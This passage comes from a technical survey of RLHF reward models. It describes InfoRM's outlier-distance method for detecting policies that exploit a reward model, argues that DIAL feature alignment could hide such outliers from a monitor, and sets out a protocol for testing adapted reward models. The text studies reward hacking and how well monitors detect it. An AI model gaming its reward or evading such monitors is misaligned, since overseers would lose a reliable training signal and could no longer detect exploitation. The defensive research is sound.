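Unlabelled policy samples can also help without any further training of the reward model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use them to detect exploitation. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short random code $s$ and computes the score from that. With $x$ for the responses and $y$ for the preference label, training maximizes

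$$I(s; y) - \beta\, I(x; s \mid y)$$

so the code should keep what predicts the label and drop everything else about the responses. This part of the method uses only labelled pairs.

When Miao and colleagues trained policies against InfoRM, the responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model had codes far from those of the starting policy's responses. Normal responses from the trained policies stayed close. The pattern held for four language models on fifteen datasets. To measure the distance, they used

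$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the codes for the starting policy's responses. In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. A developer can track the share of responses that are improbably far away and stop training when it rises, or subtract a multiple of $D(s)$ from the reward.

With Llama 2, the policy trained against InfoRM won 58.5% of helpfulness comparisons with one trained against an ordinary reward model, and lost 13.9%. Subtracting the distance penalty during training produced a policy that beat the one without it by 28.2% to 24.2% on helpfulness and by 39.2% to 16.3% on harmlessness. With Qwen2.5, however, the InfoRM policy lost on harmlessness, by 37.8% to 29.7%, to one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. GPT-4 both judged these comparisons and identified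 the exploiting responses, so any systematic error in its judgments would affect both results.

The distance measures how much a response differs from what the starting policy would write, so a brilliant answer of a new kind could be as much of an outlier as a bad one. The penalty works only if bad changes move the codes further than good ones do.

### Could alignment hide the outliers?

DIAL trains the features of policy samples to match those of labelled responses, which might remove this warning sign. Suppose 20% of the policy's samples exploit the reward model and their features lie ten units from the rest, while the other samples already match the labelled responses. The Wasserstein distance is then $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, all of it from the exploiting samples, so the loss trains the network to move their features in among the others. A monitor that looks for outliers in the aligned features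 would then stop flagging these samples, even though the policy was still producing them.

The responses would also look ordinary to the reward head, and some could end up among the good labelled responses, as in the earlier DIAL example.

But moving the outliers may also remove the policy's incentive to produce them. If every policy sample has features within the range of the labelled responses, none can score higher than the best labelled response. For example, if a reward model gives 0.01 points per word and has seen labelled answers of up to 300 words, a policy could earn 20 points with a 2,000-word answer. If alignment moved that answer's features into the labelled range, it could earn at most 3 points, so the policy could still exploit the reward model but would gain much less.

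How much this protects the reward model depends on whether the limit holds when the policy changes again, since alignment only affects the features of the samples used for it and similar ones. Alignment may also have less to hide than the argument assumes, because Miao and colleagues saw the outliers in InfoRM's compressed codes but not in an ordinary reward model, which is what DIAL starts from. A cautious developer could keep an unaligned copy of InfoRM as a monitor while adapting a separate reward model for training. Comparing the outliers before and after alignment, on responses checked for exploitation, would show whether alignment hides signs of it.

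### Optimizing against the adapted model from scratch

To find out whether adaptation makes a reward model harder to exploit, an evaluator would have to finish the adaptation, freeze the result and try to exploit it. The test would go as follows:

1. Freeze the adapted reward model, the original, and a control retrained for just as long on the labelled pairs alone.
2. Train new policies against each of them, from the same starting model and with several random seeds. Give the reward models no new samples or labels.
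3. At regular intervals, record the KL divergence, the learned reward and the gold reward.
4. Plot both rewards against the divergence, and continue well past the point where the gold reward peaks.

If adaptation worked, the gold reward should peak higher, and the gap between the two rewards at a given divergence should be smaller. A smaller gap alone isn't enough evidence, because a reward model that gives every response the same score has no gap but provides no training signal. The evaluator also has to put all the scores on a common scale, for example by normalizing each reward model's scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one on the starting policy's samples. Otherwise MetaRM, which spreads scores apart, might look more exploitable because its scores are larger.

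Comparisons between reward models should use the same optimizer, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward. Curves of reward against KL divergence therefore can't be compared directly across the two methods. They also found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, so leaving it out makes the full curve easier to see.

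A best-of-n version would take little compute. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, about a million in total. Once the gold model has scored such a pool, an evaluator can test any number of adapted reward models on it without training a policy. But best-of-8,192 corresponds to a divergence of only about 8, and the collapse that Wolf and colleagues observed began around 200. The test can therefore reveal a bad reward model, but a model that passes could still fail at higher divergence.

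Some published experiments include parts of this test. The RLP and REED experiments trained new policies against frozen, adapted reward models, but the RLP paper reports only final win rates and the REED paper plots only the true reward. In DIAL and R2M, the reward model kept changing during training, and MetaRM's later rounds have no matching run with an ordinary reward model.

GRM has the most complete measurements, with gold-reward curves for both best-of-n and PPO, but its token loss doesn't use policy samples. Running the same evaluation on RLP's retrained reward model and the retrained control would provide most of the missing evidence.
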